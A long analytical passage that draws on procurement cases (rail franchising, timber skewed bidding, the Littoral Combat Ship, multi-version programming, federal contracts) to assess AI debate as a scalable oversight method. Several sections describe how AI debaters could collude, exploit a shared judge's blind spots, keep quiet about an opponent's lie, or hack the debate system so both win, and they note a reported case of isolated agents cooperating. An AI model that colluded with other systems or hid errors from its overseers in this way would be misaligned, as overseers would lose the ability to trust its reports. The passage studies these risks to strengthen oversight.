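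The auditors expected refunds of the bidders' costs to be the largest item. If refunds made up nearly all the difference between £50 million and the £8.9 million already listed, each of the four bidders spent about £10 million, five times as much as the Department. This estimate is rough because the total may include other costs, but it fits Laidlaw's description of a stark contrast between the two sides' resources.

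MPs disagreed somewhat about who was most to blame. The Public Accounts Committee emphasised poor leadership and the failure to act on legal advice. Louise Ellman, who chaired the Transport Committee, held ministers responsible for rushing a difficult reform but said some civil servants had misled them, according to Business Travel News Europe's *Ministers to blame for West Coast failure say MPs*. Laidlaw made no findings about individuals because the Department was investigating its staff separately.

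These facts support Kettl's argument for a smart buyer, since earlier, cheaper checks would probably have prevented the failure. A single case cannot show how much a buyer's skill matters across thousands of contracts, so that requires statistical studies.

### Appealing to a higher judge

Virgin's challenge worked because a court had power over the buyer. In a judicial review, a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether it made the best choice. A judge who knew nothing about railways could have compared the February guidance with what the committee did on 27 June. This resembles the last step in the prime-counting debate, when the judge divides 15 by 3. The court did not need to predict how many people would travel between London and Manchester in 2025, which would have been far harder.

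The narrowness of the question is also why the challenge did not identify the right winner. Showing that the Department had broken its own rules was enough to undo the award to FirstGroup, but it did not show that Virgin's bid was better. The Department also paused three other franchise competitions. Virgin kept the line under a temporary extension to November 2014, although nobody had established that its main allegation was true. A right of appeal therefore gives losers a reason to look for any fault in the procedure, including one that made no difference to the result.

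AI debate could similarly let a losing debater ask a more careful judge, with more time and expert help, to review the verdict. This judge would see only disputed verdicts, so a developer could spend much more on each one than on an ordinary debate. But a debater rewarded only for winning would appeal every time it lost. Virgin had to pay lawyers and risk losing in court, and a developer would need a similar deterrent, such as a penalty for failed appeals. If the penalty were too high, a debater that was only fairly sure of a mistake would not appeal.

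The timing of a challenge also matters. The Department had to wait two weeks after announcing the award before signing the contract, which gave Virgin time to go to court before FirstGroup took over. In AI debate, an appeal would be much less useful if a developer had already trained a system on the disputed verdict.

A higher judge also needs some independence from the first. The committee that reviewed the award on 2 August relied on the project team's account of its own work and repeated the team's mistake. If an AI developer used a larger version of the same model to hear appeals, the two judges might share a systematic error, and a debater that had learned to exploit the first judge might also persuade the second.

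## Timber auctions: bidders who profit from the buyer's error instead of reporting it

Virgin challenged the Department's decision because it had lost. A firm that spots the buyer's mistake while the contest is still open can instead keep quiet and build its bid around the mistake. Firms did this hundreds of times in timber sales in the national forests of the western United States. The US Forest Service published its estimate of what each tract contained, the bidders sent their own surveyors, and a firm that found an error could profit from it.

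### How to profit from a wrong estimate

The Service sold timber there in what it called scale sales. Its staff surveyed a tract, estimated the volume of each species and announced the figures at least 30 days before the auction. Each firm then bid a price per unit for each species, no lower than a minimum set by the Service. The Service multiplied these prices by its own estimates, and the firm with the highest total won. But the winner paid its bid prices on the volumes it actually removed, and it had several years to cut the timber.

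Athey and Levin (2001), in *Information and Competition in U.S. Forest Service Timber Auctions*, explain that the main aim was to reduce the winner's risk, because a firm that had to pay a fixed sum for an uncertain amount of wood would bid less. The drawback is that the Service chose the winner using one set of volumes and charged it using another.

Suppose the Service estimates that a tract contains 100 units each of species A and species B, when it contains 60 of A and 140 of B. One firm bids $50 a unit for both. Another, whose surveyors have noticed the error, bids $90 for A and $10 for B. Both bids total $10,000 on the Service's estimates. The first firm would pay $10,000 for the 200 units it cuts. The second would pay $5,400 for A and $1,400 for B, a total of $6,800.

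In the trade, this is called skewed bidding. It is risky because the firm's surveyors may be wrong too. If the tract turned out to hold 140 units of A and 60 of B, the second firm would have to pay $13,200.

GAO's *Skewed Bidding Presents Costly Problems For The Forest Service Timber Sales Program* (1983) describes an auction at Badger Mountain in California. One firm bid $1,770.50 per thousand board feet for incense-cedar, a minor species on the tract, and the minimum price for everything else. The Forest Service had appraised the cedar at $73.63. The firm's total bid of $2.64 million beat the runner-up's by $1,406. The firm then removed 13% less cedar, 14% more ponderosa pine and 55% more fir than the Service had estimated. It paid $2.58 million, $327,000 less than the same timber would have brought in at the runner-up's prices.

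In fiscal years 1980 and 1981, 755 of the 3,577 sales worth $2,000 or more in the three western regions went to firms that had bid above the Service's minimum on only one species.

### What the bidders knew

GAO's count shows that skewing was common, but a firm could skew its bid on a hunch. Athey and Levin tested whether bidders really knew more than the Service. They matched bids from 697 oral auctions, held in Oregon and Washington between 1976 and 1990, with records of the timber each winner later removed. Every tract had two main species, so a bid could be skewed only toward one or the other. The Service's estimate of the split between species was wrong by more than five percentage points in 45% of the sales and by more than ten in 17%.

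The winning bid leaned towards the overestimated species in 58% of the sales. This is only modestly better than chance, but in a sample of this size it is very unlikely to be luck. Most of the advantage came from the 480 sales where the Service was wrong by more than 2.5 points. In those sales, 233 winning bids leaned strongly the right way and 138 strongly the wrong way, compared with 87 and 82 in the other 217 sales. Winners also leaned further when the error was larger. In a smaller set of 63 sealed-bid sales in California, the winner leaned the right way 65% of the time.

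If the Service made the same mistake everywhere, bidders could have produced some of this pattern without surveying anything, by leaning the same way in every sale. Athey and Levin controlled for what the Service had published about each tract and still found that the lean followed the error on the particular tract, by about $3.70 per thousand board feet for each percentage point of error.

A winner might also have made the estimate wrong after the auction, by smashing or abandoning the trees it had bid a high price on. GAO found that foresters worried about this. In the Mendocino National Forest, where a firm had bid $4,100 for sugar pine that generally sold for about $200, the supervisor's precautions included mapping, painting and numbering every sugar pine. On another sale, the buyer cut 94% of the timber but left two-thirds of the cedar, which represented about $600,000 in revenue.

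Athey and Levin doubt that such behaviour explains their results. The second-highest bidder skewed its bid in the right direction as often as the winner, although it did not harvest the timber. The fourth-highest bidder was right only half the time.

The surveys were inexpensive. One firm put the typical cost at $10 an acre, which comes to about $3,800 for an average tract, or 0.6% of the tract's value. With about six bidders at each auction, the firms together might have spent $23,000 surveying the same trees. None of them had to give the results to the Service.

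### How much competition gives back

Suppose both species on the example tract are worth $50 a unit to any firm, so the timber is worth $10,000, and the Service's minimum price is $10 a unit. If only one firm knows the true volumes, its rivals will stop bidding at a score of $10,000. The informed firm can then win by offering slightly more than $90 for A and $10 for B, for a profit of nearly $3,200.

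If two firms know the true volumes, they will outbid each other until no profit is left. Profit reaches zero when one of them offers $143.33 for A and $10 for B. This bid scores $15,333 on the Service's figures, but the winner pays $10,000. The Service gets the full value of its timber, and its estimate remains wrong.

The real auctions seem to have been closer to this outcome than to the one with a single informed firm. When the Service's error was five percentage points larger, the gap between the winner's bid and its payment was about $4 per thousand board feet wider. But the winning bid was also about $3.22 higher, so the Service received only about $0.76 less. Athey and Levin conclude that the gains from skewing were "largely competed away".

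The $0.76 estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from a loss of about $3.70, nearly the whole gap, to a gain of about $2.20. In an earlier version of the study, which took fuller account of the minimum prices, Athey and Levin found a loss of similar size that was statistically distinguishable from zero. Competition probably returned most, but not all, of the bidders' gain to the Service.

GAO's figures look worse. It studied 119 skewed sales where firms had finished cutting. On 33 of them, the best losing bid would have brought in more, about $2.9 million more in total, while on nine the skewed bid had brought in an extra $930,000. But GAO chose some of the forests because they had trouble with skewed bidding, and its comparison assumes that the losers would have made the same bids under different rules. Athey and Levin point out that any rule change would affect how everyone bids.

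Competition doesn't always work this well. Jung, Lamarche and colleagues (2019) found that strategic bidding increased firms' markups on road contracts in Vermont, where firms bid a price for each item and can often predict which quantities will change later.

### Whether the Service learned anything

In the example, no firm gains by telling the Service about its error. If the Service corrected its figures, every firm would compete on equal terms and the price would be $10,000. A firm that alone knew the truth would lose its profit of nearly $3,200, and a firm with an equally well-informed rival would be no better off.

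The bidders competed for the tract, but none had an interest in the Service learning what was on it. Milgrom and Roberts's result depends on someone wanting the relevant fact known. Its other conditions were met, since at least some firms knew of the Service's error and the Service could have checked a report by counting the trees again.

In Athey and Levin's model, a bidder who does not exploit the error, and so earns the same margin on each species, loses to one who skews its bids. The firms whose surveys differ most from the Service's estimate bid the most. The winner therefore tends to be the firm that expects to gain most from the error.

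The bids did contain some information. Anyone who saw an offer of $1,770.50 for cedar could guess that the bidder expected to find less of it than the Service did. Rival firms seem to have learned from each other in this way. In the oral auctions, the leading bids were skewed toward the species the Service had overestimated more often than the lower bids were. Athey and Levin found no such difference in the sealed-bid sales, where firms couldn't react to each other. But the winning bid was skewed the wrong way in more than two sales out of five, so a Service official couldn't have relied on any single winning bid.

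The Service had a better source in its own records. GAO examined 18 sales in California's Lassen National Forest in which incense-cedar was a minor species and found that the Service had overestimated the cedar in 16. Managers said that meeting a proposed standard for estimating individual species would take two or three times as many survey staff. Correcting for an error that was nearly always in the same direction would have been much cheaper, because it only required comparing finished sales with their estimates.

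Other public sellers of timber dealt with this by making firms spread their premium across all the species in proportion to volume and value. In 1993 the Service limited how far a firm could raise its price for one species above the minimum, relative to its whole bid. In the example, a rule that spread the premium would force both firms to bid $50 for each species. This protects the price, but the Service still doesn't find out that it has underestimated B by 40 units, and firms have no more reason than before to report it.

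A timber seller can accept this because it mainly wants money, but the judge in an AI debate wants the right answer. If two debaters exploit the judge's misconception equally well, the contest is fair, but the judge learns nothing from it.

### Why competitors leave a cost hidden

Firms may also keep quiet about each other's hidden costs. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) shows why a printer maker may have no reason to warn customers about the price of its competitor's ink.

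Suppose a printer costs $100 to make and a lifetime's supply of ink costs $20. Most firms charge $80 for the ink, but a customer who thinks ahead can buy refills elsewhere for $30. If half the customers don't think about ink, these firms earn an average of $30 per customer on it, and competition drives the price of the printer down to $70. Now an honest firm enters the market and sells both the printer and the ink at cost.

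| What the customer does | Printer | Ink | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the cheap printer without thinking about ink | $70 | $80 | $150 |
| Buys the cheap printer and refills | $70 | $30 | $100 |
| Buys from the honest firm | $100 | $20 | $120 |

Customers who don't think about ink compare $70 with $100 and buy the cheap printer. If the honest firm advertised the true cost of its rivals' ink, customers who understood the advertisement would buy the cheap printer and use refills, which costs them $20 less than buying from the honest firm. The honest firm would pay for the advertisement without winning any of its rivals' customers.

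Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". It arises when the hidden item has a close substitute, as ink does here. They show that firms can keep hiding such costs in highly competitive markets even if advertising is free.

In construction, a bidder may keep quiet about a flaw in the design. Suppose a builder notices that the plans for a school leave out a drain. If it reports the error, the school will correct the plans and every bidder will include the drain in its price, at a cost of $40,000. If it says nothing and wins, it can add the drain later at a cost of $100,000 and charge $150,000, because by then the school can't easily hire anyone else. A builder who foresees this can cut its bid by up to $50,000. If several builders foresee it, they will lower their bids until that profit is gone, much as the timber firms did. But the school still pays $60,000 more than if somebody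 had reported the error, because adding the drain late costs that much more.

*Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement* (Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis, 2009) studies how private owners in Northern California chose their builders. Owners negotiated 43% of the contracts with a single builder and opened only 18% to all bidders. They rarely used auctions for complex projects, on which auctions performed poorly. Bajari and colleagues suggest that auctions "may stifle communication" between buyers and sellers. This is an inference, because the contract records show how owners chose builders but not what the builders kept to themselves. Governments have less freedom to avoid auctions, because most industrialised countries require them by law for contracts above a certain value, partly to prevent favouritism.

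### Whether a zero-sum reward solves the problem

The timber firms and the builders can all gain at the buyer's expense. Irving and colleagues decided against rewarding both debaters because a zero-sum game rules out this kind of shared gain.

If two informed timber firms agreed to take turns winning tracts like the one in the example for $6,800, each would make $3,200 on every second tract, whereas competition would leave them with no profit. Two equally good debaters who took turns winning would each win half their debates, just as they would without an agreement. Either could do better by breaking the agreement, since a debater who exposes the other's lie should nearly always win. Irving and colleagues extend the argument to debaters who remember earlier debates. A series of zero-sum games is itself zero-sum, so a debater gains nothing by sparing its opponent now in return for a favour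 later.

The argument assumes that the debaters care only about the reward. Suppose exposing a lie raises a debater's chance of winning from 50% to 100%, a gain of half a win. Let *v* be how much the debater values the judge believing the lie, measured in wins. It will speak up if *v* is less than one half and keep quiet if *v* is more. The developer sets the reward for winning, but *v* depends on the system's other goals. If both debaters have the same positive *v*, their combined payoff is 1 + 2*v* if both keep quiet and 1 if either exposes the lie, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

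Firms often have interests outside a contest, such as hoping for subcontracts from a rival. An AI system might similarly want a particular plan to go ahead, and two copies of one network would probably want the same thing. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents meant to be isolated from one another had cooperated, so a developer can't assume that debaters will be unable to coordinate.

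Training should weaken such preferences, because a debater that occasionally exposes a lie wins more often. Exploration hacking would prevent this if neither copy of the model ever exposed a lie.

Irving and colleagues consider an extreme case in which one debater hacks the system that runs the debate so that both win forever. They note that the other debater could win by pointing out the attempt. But that would earn it only one win, while keeping quiet would bring it endless wins. They are uneasy about this too. They think debate is safer if the debaters stay honest throughout training and if debate can also correct a sudden, large defection. If safety rests only on the debaters' record of honesty, they expect that a big enough disturbance would probably undermine it.

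Even debaters who want only to win may leave some of the judge's mistakes uncorrected. If the judge trusts any claim that includes a precise figure, both debaters will learn to supply such figures, and each will win about half the time. A debater who warned the judge would remove its opponent's advantage along with its own, and would still win about half the time. It has a reason to warn the judge only if its opponent is better at exploiting the habit.

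As early as 1972, several California timber buyers that had suffered from skewed bidding joined individual national forests in asking the Forest Service to prohibit it. Regional managers were reluctant to make major changes because they thought nobody had shown that the practice did harm. Firms took years to finish cutting a tract, so the Service had little evidence, and the timber industry supported skewed bidding. GAO published its comparison of bids and harvests in 1983, after a congressman asked for one.

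## The Littoral Combat Ship: two rivals answer the same flawed requirement

The timber firms found the Forest Service's errors and kept quiet about them. Rivalry can also fail when the buyer's requirements are flawed, because a firm can win by meeting them exactly. In 2010 the US Navy ended a contest between two very different designs for its Littoral Combat Ship by buying both, at prices it thought were good. The Pentagon's testers expected neither design to survive high-intensity combat, and they attributed this to the Navy's requirements.

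### How the Navy came to buy both designs

The Navy wanted a small, fast ship for coastal waters where it preferred not to send its larger warships. Its early programme summary, *Littoral Combatant Ship (LCS)*, lists three tasks: fighting small hostile boats, clearing mines and hunting submarines. GAO's *National Defense* (2010) describes the concept as having two parts, the ship itself and a "mission package" of equipment that the crew could change to suit the task.

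Two industry teams designed and built the first ships. Lockheed's team built a single-hulled steel ship at a yard in Wisconsin. General Dynamics led the other team, which built a three-hulled aluminium ship at Austal's yard in Alabama. Austal later became the prime contractor for that design.

In September 2009 the Navy announced that it would choose one of the two rivals. On 3 November 2010 it told Congress that it would rather give each builder a contract for ten ships (Congressional Research Service, 2011). This required new legal authority, and the Navy said it would pick a single winner if Congress had not granted it by 14 December. The bidders then agreed to hold their prices until 30 December (Congressional Research Service, 2011). Congress passed the law on 21 December, and the Navy signed both contracts on the 29th.

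Under the new contracts, Lockheed's first ship cost about $437 million and Austal's about $432 million. The first ship of each design had cost more than $600 million, roughly three times the $220 million the Navy had originally hoped to pay. This comparison overstates the savings from the contest, because the contract prices leave out government-supplied equipment and the first ship of a class usually costs more than later ones. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Navy also estimated that buying both designs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars less than its 2009 plan, which it never carried out. Still, the two contract prices were only about 1% apart, as one would expect if each firm was afraid of losing.

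Buying both designs also left no loser like Virgin with a reason to challenge the decision. Each shipbuilder had ten ships to build, and criticising the requirement would have risked its own order.

### What the testers found

The office of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) made the assessment that led to the cancellation of the Sergeant York. In its fiscal year 2010 report, DOT&E noted that the Navy had put the new ship in Survivability Level 1. The design therefore did not have to include the features that keep a ship operating in combat, and the testers did not expect the ship to be much use after a weapon hit it.

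DOT&E repeated this warning for years. In its report for fiscal year 2014, it explained that the requirements allowed for a ship that its crew might have to abandon in circumstances where the crew of another warship would not. In 2016 the Navy tested both designs by setting off explosions in the water nearby, and DOT&E reported that the results so far had not changed its assessment of either.

The Navy replied that each type of ship has its own place on the survivability scale, and that these ships were built for speed and meant to leave a fight when they had to, Defense Daily reported. Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel was less satisfied, and in February 2014 he limited the purchase to 32 ships instead of 52 until the Navy had considered tougher alternatives, according to DefenceTalk.

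Michael Gilmore, who directed the test office, also told the Senate Armed Services Committee in December 2016 that all the ships and their mission packages had suffered "significant and repeated reliability problems" (Gilmore 2016). In the mine-clearing equipment, for example, the helicopter often lost its fibre-optic link to the device meant to destroy the mine. Gilmore also blamed the small crews for limiting what the ships could do.

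The Navy had expected the ships to serve for about 25 years. In 2021 it retired the first ship of each design, after 11 and 12 years. In 2022 it cancelled the anti-submarine package and proposed retiring nine of Lockheed's ships, which also had faulty gears. One of them, the *Sioux City*, left service in 2023 after less than five years. By the end of that year the Navy had retired seven ships.

### A shared error or a badly framed question

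Neither bidder's design was tough enough. Both firms may have made the same mistake, such as overestimating how well a light hull would withstand an explosion, or they may have understood the weakness and built what the Navy asked for.

The evidence supports the second explanation. The testers attributed the weakness to the requirements, not to a miscalculation by either builder. One hull was steel and the other aluminium, and teams with such different designs are unlikely to have made the same engineering mistake. The weakness was also not hidden from the Navy, which had chosen the survivability level itself.

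It is less clear that the requirement was wrong from the start. A ship that clears mines and chases small boats may not need to withstand a missile, and building it to do so would have made it slower or more expensive. DOT&E objected more specifically to the Navy's later plan to station the ships abroad, where they might be drawn into intense naval combat. On this reading, the Navy's mistake was to plan to use the ships for something the requirement didn't cover.

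Neither bidder had much reason to object to the requirement. Suppose a stronger hull would add $40 million to the price of either ship. A firm that included it would lose to one that didn't, because the Navy had not asked for it. A firm that persuaded the Navy to change the requirement would gain only if its own design were cheaper to strengthen than its rival's. If the change cost both firms the same, the one that proposed it would have used up time and goodwill without improving its chances of winning.

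The other troubles had different causes. Only one design had the faulty gears, so the two rivals did not share that error. The Navy bought the mission packages separately from the hulls, so the shipbuilders were not competing over them and neither could win by pointing out a weak fibre-optic link.

The question in an AI debate has the same role as the requirement in a procurement contest. If a judge asks which of two designs meets a specification at the lower price, both debaters can tell the truth and the judge can still choose the wrong ship. A debater will object to the question only if the judge might reward the objection, so the judge needs some idea of what the answer is for.

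### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Rivals may also make the same mistakes when the requirement is sound. The Navy's contest can't show how often this happens, because the flawed requirement was enough to explain the result. Measuring it would require giving many people the same sound specification and checking whether they made errors in the same places.

Engineers had proposed making critical systems safer by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions and taking a majority vote. The calculations behind this method depended on the versions failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption on 27 programs by students at two American universities. The students worked alone from the same specification for a system that reads radar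 signals and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment.

The programs were very good. When Knight and Leveson ran them on a million randomly generated cases, six never failed and the worst failed on about 1%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened about 127 times, given the programs' individual failure rates. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

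One condition required the students' programs to work out whether three points lay on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0° or 180°, but more than one student forgot the 180° case. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame for any of the common faults, because researchers had already used an earlier version in another experiment and removed its ambiguities. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

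Algirdas Avizienis, who had championed the voting method, and several of his former students objected that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson cited a NASA study of 20 programs that were written with a method close to the one the critics recommended. That study also found that failures were not independent.

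Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to five coding systems running 23 different models and had each model write the program in three languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests and went on to a million more.

| | Students' programs | AI-written programs |
|---|---|---|
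| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Cases on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Expected if failures were independent | About 127 | About 115 |
| Average failures per million, one program | About 700 | 387 |
| Average failures per million, three programs voting | About 40 | 131 |

Voting still helped, as about two-thirds of the possible groups of three AI-written programs never failed as a group. But it helped much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. Three students' programs voting together would then have failed about once in a million cases, instead of 40 times.

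Ron and colleagues traced most of the AI systems' errors to parts of the specification that were particularly hard or ambiguous. Their explanation differs from Knight and Leveson's view of the same document, and it doesn't separate difficulty from ambiguity, a distinction that matters for the Navy's ship. The buyer can fix an ambiguous passage, but better drafting won't help with one that is clear but difficult. In that case, the buyer needs someone who can recognise the mistake.

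### How often AI models make the same mistake

Two copies of one model should share more errors than two students do. Much of the evidence for shared errors concerns different models, which is more worrying because it suggests that a developer may not avoid the problem by using another company's model as the second debater.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the average pair did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models on another, the average pair did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed.

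Some of this may reflect the questions. A tempting wrong option will attract many models, as it would many students, and Kim and colleagues note that better models may prefer wrong answers that are closer to the truth. But the reason may not matter much for a debate, because if both debaters choose the tempting option, neither has an immediate reason to challenge it.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for the fact that two accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Their measure is

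κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right 64% of the time and they would give the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, for an expected agreement of 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, κ is about 0.42, where zero would mean they agree no more than independent models would.

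Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. They also had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others, and every judge tended to give higher scores to models that made the same mistakes it did. One judge marked 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its own family correct, but 67% of those from an unrelated model that had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions. In AI debate, the judge is often a weaker AI model, and if it shares the debaters' error, it won't correct it and may reward the debater who repeats it.

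These were mostly models from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones seem to have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. The three came from different companies and were each right 91 to 93% of the time, yet they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. In general, *n* judges with an average correlation ρ give roughly as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent judges. Here that is 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4.

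Human rivals are probably less alike than rival AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from different companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Because this comparison is about forecasting, it is only indirect evidence about rival shipbuilders.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 got the same 17 wrong. No method of choosing among their answers, including a debate that ends with one of them, could score above 94.8% on that set. With only 17 such problems, the true rate of shared failure could be anywhere from 3 to 8%.

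In other cases somebody does know the answer. On a test of Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. A debate could recover the correct answers that the vote missed, if the one model that was right took part and could show the judge why.

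### Finding a flaw when rewarded for it

Supporters of debate have a good reply to most of this evidence. These studies measured what models say when asked a question, but a debater only has to find a flaw in its opponent's answer when rewarded for doing so. It doesn't need to know the truth unprompted. A student who forgot the 180° case might spot it quickly if offered money for an input that breaks a classmate's program.

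*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) offers some support. Smaller models were worse than leading ones at checking proofs, but several matched them when given a set of specialised prompts, each designed for a particular way of checking. The smaller models already had most of the necessary mathematical ability but lacked the right approach to each proof. An opponent with something to gain might have a reason to look for that approach.

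The reply also weakens some discouraging results about AI models in discussion. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), three agents were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more likely to end up unanimously wrong when they discussed a question than when they reconsidered it separately. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) examined 100 failed discussions by hand and attributed 65 of them to agents reinforcing each other's false assumptions. Researchers call these exchanges "multi-agent debate", but the agents were trying to agree on an answer, and none gained by proving another wrong. The results are a reason to keep the rivalry, but they provide little evidence about what happens when only one side can win.

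But an incentive to find a mistake doesn't guarantee the ability to find it. Knight and Leveson cite a later experiment by Shimeall and Leveson on eight programs, in which even extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults that made programs fail together. They thought this made sense, because people who write tests are likely to overlook the same cases as people who write programs. A copy of a model may similarly fail to look for flaws where the model habitually goes wrong.

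Training could help, since a debater that tries an unusual objection and wins will try it more often. Neither the leaderboard comparisons nor the group discussions show how much it would help. It seems most likely to work when the judge can recognise the objection at once, as with an input that makes a program fail. If the judge shares the debaters' blind spot and has nothing to check, a debater who finds the right objection by chance may lose, and training will teach it not to raise that objection again.

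A developer could also choose an opponent with different weaknesses. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of smaller open-weight models (whose developers publish the trained network), compared with about 0.4 among the leading models. But the smaller models were much less accurate, so the debaters would no longer be evenly matched. A weaker model might still be useful as an extra critic, provided the judge can check its objections and doesn't just count votes.

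None of this would have fixed the Navy's requirement. A debater rewarded for finding flaws in its opponent's answer has no reason to criticise a question that both have answered correctly. A developer could appoint a critic to challenge the question itself, much as DOT&E had to assess whether a ship would work in war, regardless of what the contract required. The testers put their warning in writing in the same fiscal year as the Navy's contest, but a Defense Secretary did not cut the order until 2014.

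## Federal contract data: whether skilled buyers matter when bidders compete

The Littoral Combat Ship and the West Coast franchise are well documented because they went badly. There is rarely an inquiry when a buyer who knows little gets a good result because bidders were keen, so famous failures probably exaggerate how much buyers need to know. Single cases also lack a comparison. The Department for Transport had lost many of its rail staff before the West Coast contest, but nobody can rerun the contest with those staff still in place. With thousands of contracts, economists can at least compare stronger buying offices with weaker ones.

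If competition could replace expertise, a buyer's skill would make little difference when several firms compete for the work. Suppose that skilled buyers' projects overrun their budgets by 10 percentage points less than other buyers' projects on average, and that half of all contracts attract many bidders. These invented figures fit at least three accounts of what competition does:

| | Benefit of skill with few bidders | Benefit of skill with many bidders | Average benefit |
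|---|---|---|---|
| Competition replaces skill | 20 points | 0 | 10 points |
| Competition and skill work separately | 10 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| Only skilled buyers benefit from competition | 0 | 20 points | 10 points |

A study that finds an average benefit of 10 points can't tell these accounts apart. Doing so means estimating something like

overrun = *a* − *b* × skill − *c* × bidders + *d* × (skill × bidders).

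Each unit of skill then reduces the overrun by *b* − *d* × bidders. Economists call *d* the interaction between skill and competition. If *d* is positive, skill matters less as more firms bid. If *d* is zero, competition does not replace skill. If *d* is negative, skill matters more as more firms bid, as Van Slyke's argument about smart buyers implies.

### What happens when an office loses someone

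Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues (2020), in *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes*, matched 122,533 completed US federal contracts with a survey of staff in the 96 bureaus that awarded them. The contracts were for services and construction between 2010 and 2015, each worth more than $25,000, according to their summary on VoxEU, a policy website. The average contract was supposed to take 244 days but took 486, and its cost rose from about $532,000 to $892,000.

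The economists measured competence with one question from a yearly survey of federal employees: "How would you rate the overall quality of work done by your work unit?" They averaged the answers, given on a five-point scale, for each bureau. Many respondents had nothing to do with purchasing, so they were less likely to be simply grading the contracts, but their answers are also a rough guide to how well the bureau buys things.

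Comparing ratings directly with results is misleading. Staff at NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rated their units highest, and staff at the Departments of Justice and Veterans Affairs rated theirs lowest, but the two low-rated departments kept closer to their budgets and schedules. Decarolis and colleagues' explanation is that agencies with more competent staff tend to buy more complicated things, which overrun more often. Even after they controlled for the agency, the type of purchase, and the contract's size and planned length, a bureau one standard deviation more competent did only 0.05 standard deviations better on cost.

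They therefore used employee deaths, which change a bureau's competence for reasons unrelated to the contracts. One measure was whether any of a bureau's white-collar employees who were under 50 and earned $50,000 or more had died in a given year. The other was whether any of its white-collar staff had died that year in the state where the contractor was working. Such deaths are rarely predictable, and they disrupt an office, especially a badly run one that depends on a few people.

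A death in the same state lowered a bureau's competence rating by 0.14 standard deviations and the score for keeping to budget by 0.06 standard deviations. If the death affected the contract only by making the bureau less competent, a one-standard-deviation increase in competence raises the budget score by about 0.43 standard deviations (0.06 / 0.14). That is more than eight times the figure from the ordinary comparison.

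Using both kinds of death, Decarolis and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in competence reduces delays by 23% and cost overruns by 29%, and halves the number of renegotiations. If every bureau matched the NASA research centre in the top tenth of the ratings, overruns across the sample would fall by $14.7 billion, a third of the total of about $44 billion.

These effects seem large given that the bureaus' average ratings were close together, with a standard deviation of only about a tenth of a point on the five-point scale. The method also assumes that deaths affect contracts only through competence. If the person who died had been running the project, the contract could be late because nobody had replaced them yet. The economists would count this as part of competence, because a good office copes better with a loss, but a reader interested in buyers' expertise may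 prefer to treat the delay as an effect of the vacancy.

Bureau size could also matter, because a large bureau is more likely to lose someone in any given year. About 91% of the contracts came from bureaus that had lost a younger, well-paid employee, so only the other 9% serve as the comparison group for that measure. The main estimates control for each bureau's spending, which only partly reflects how many people work there.

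Decarolis and colleagues also divided competence into cooperation, incentives and skills. They could not estimate the separate effects with the same confidence, but several pieces of evidence suggested that cooperation mattered most. This fits the West Coast case, where nobody formally passed the outside lawyer's warning to senior officials. The finding is less useful for working out how much a judge has to understand, because an office can cooperate well without knowing much about what it buys.

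The study shows that more competent offices get better results on average, including on contracts that firms competed for. Contracts received 3.8 offers on average, but half received two or fewer. The benefit of competence could therefore come mostly from contracts with little competition, as in the first row of the table.

### Advertising contracts to more firms

To measure the effect of competition, an economist needs some contracts to attract more bidders for reasons unrelated to the work. An American regulation provides such contracts by normally requiring federal agencies to advertise on a government website any contract they expect to cost more than $25,000. Below that threshold, an official can invite a few firms and pin a notice to a board in the office. Jobs worth $24,000 and $26,000 are much alike, so a sudden change in results at the threshold probably comes from the advertising.

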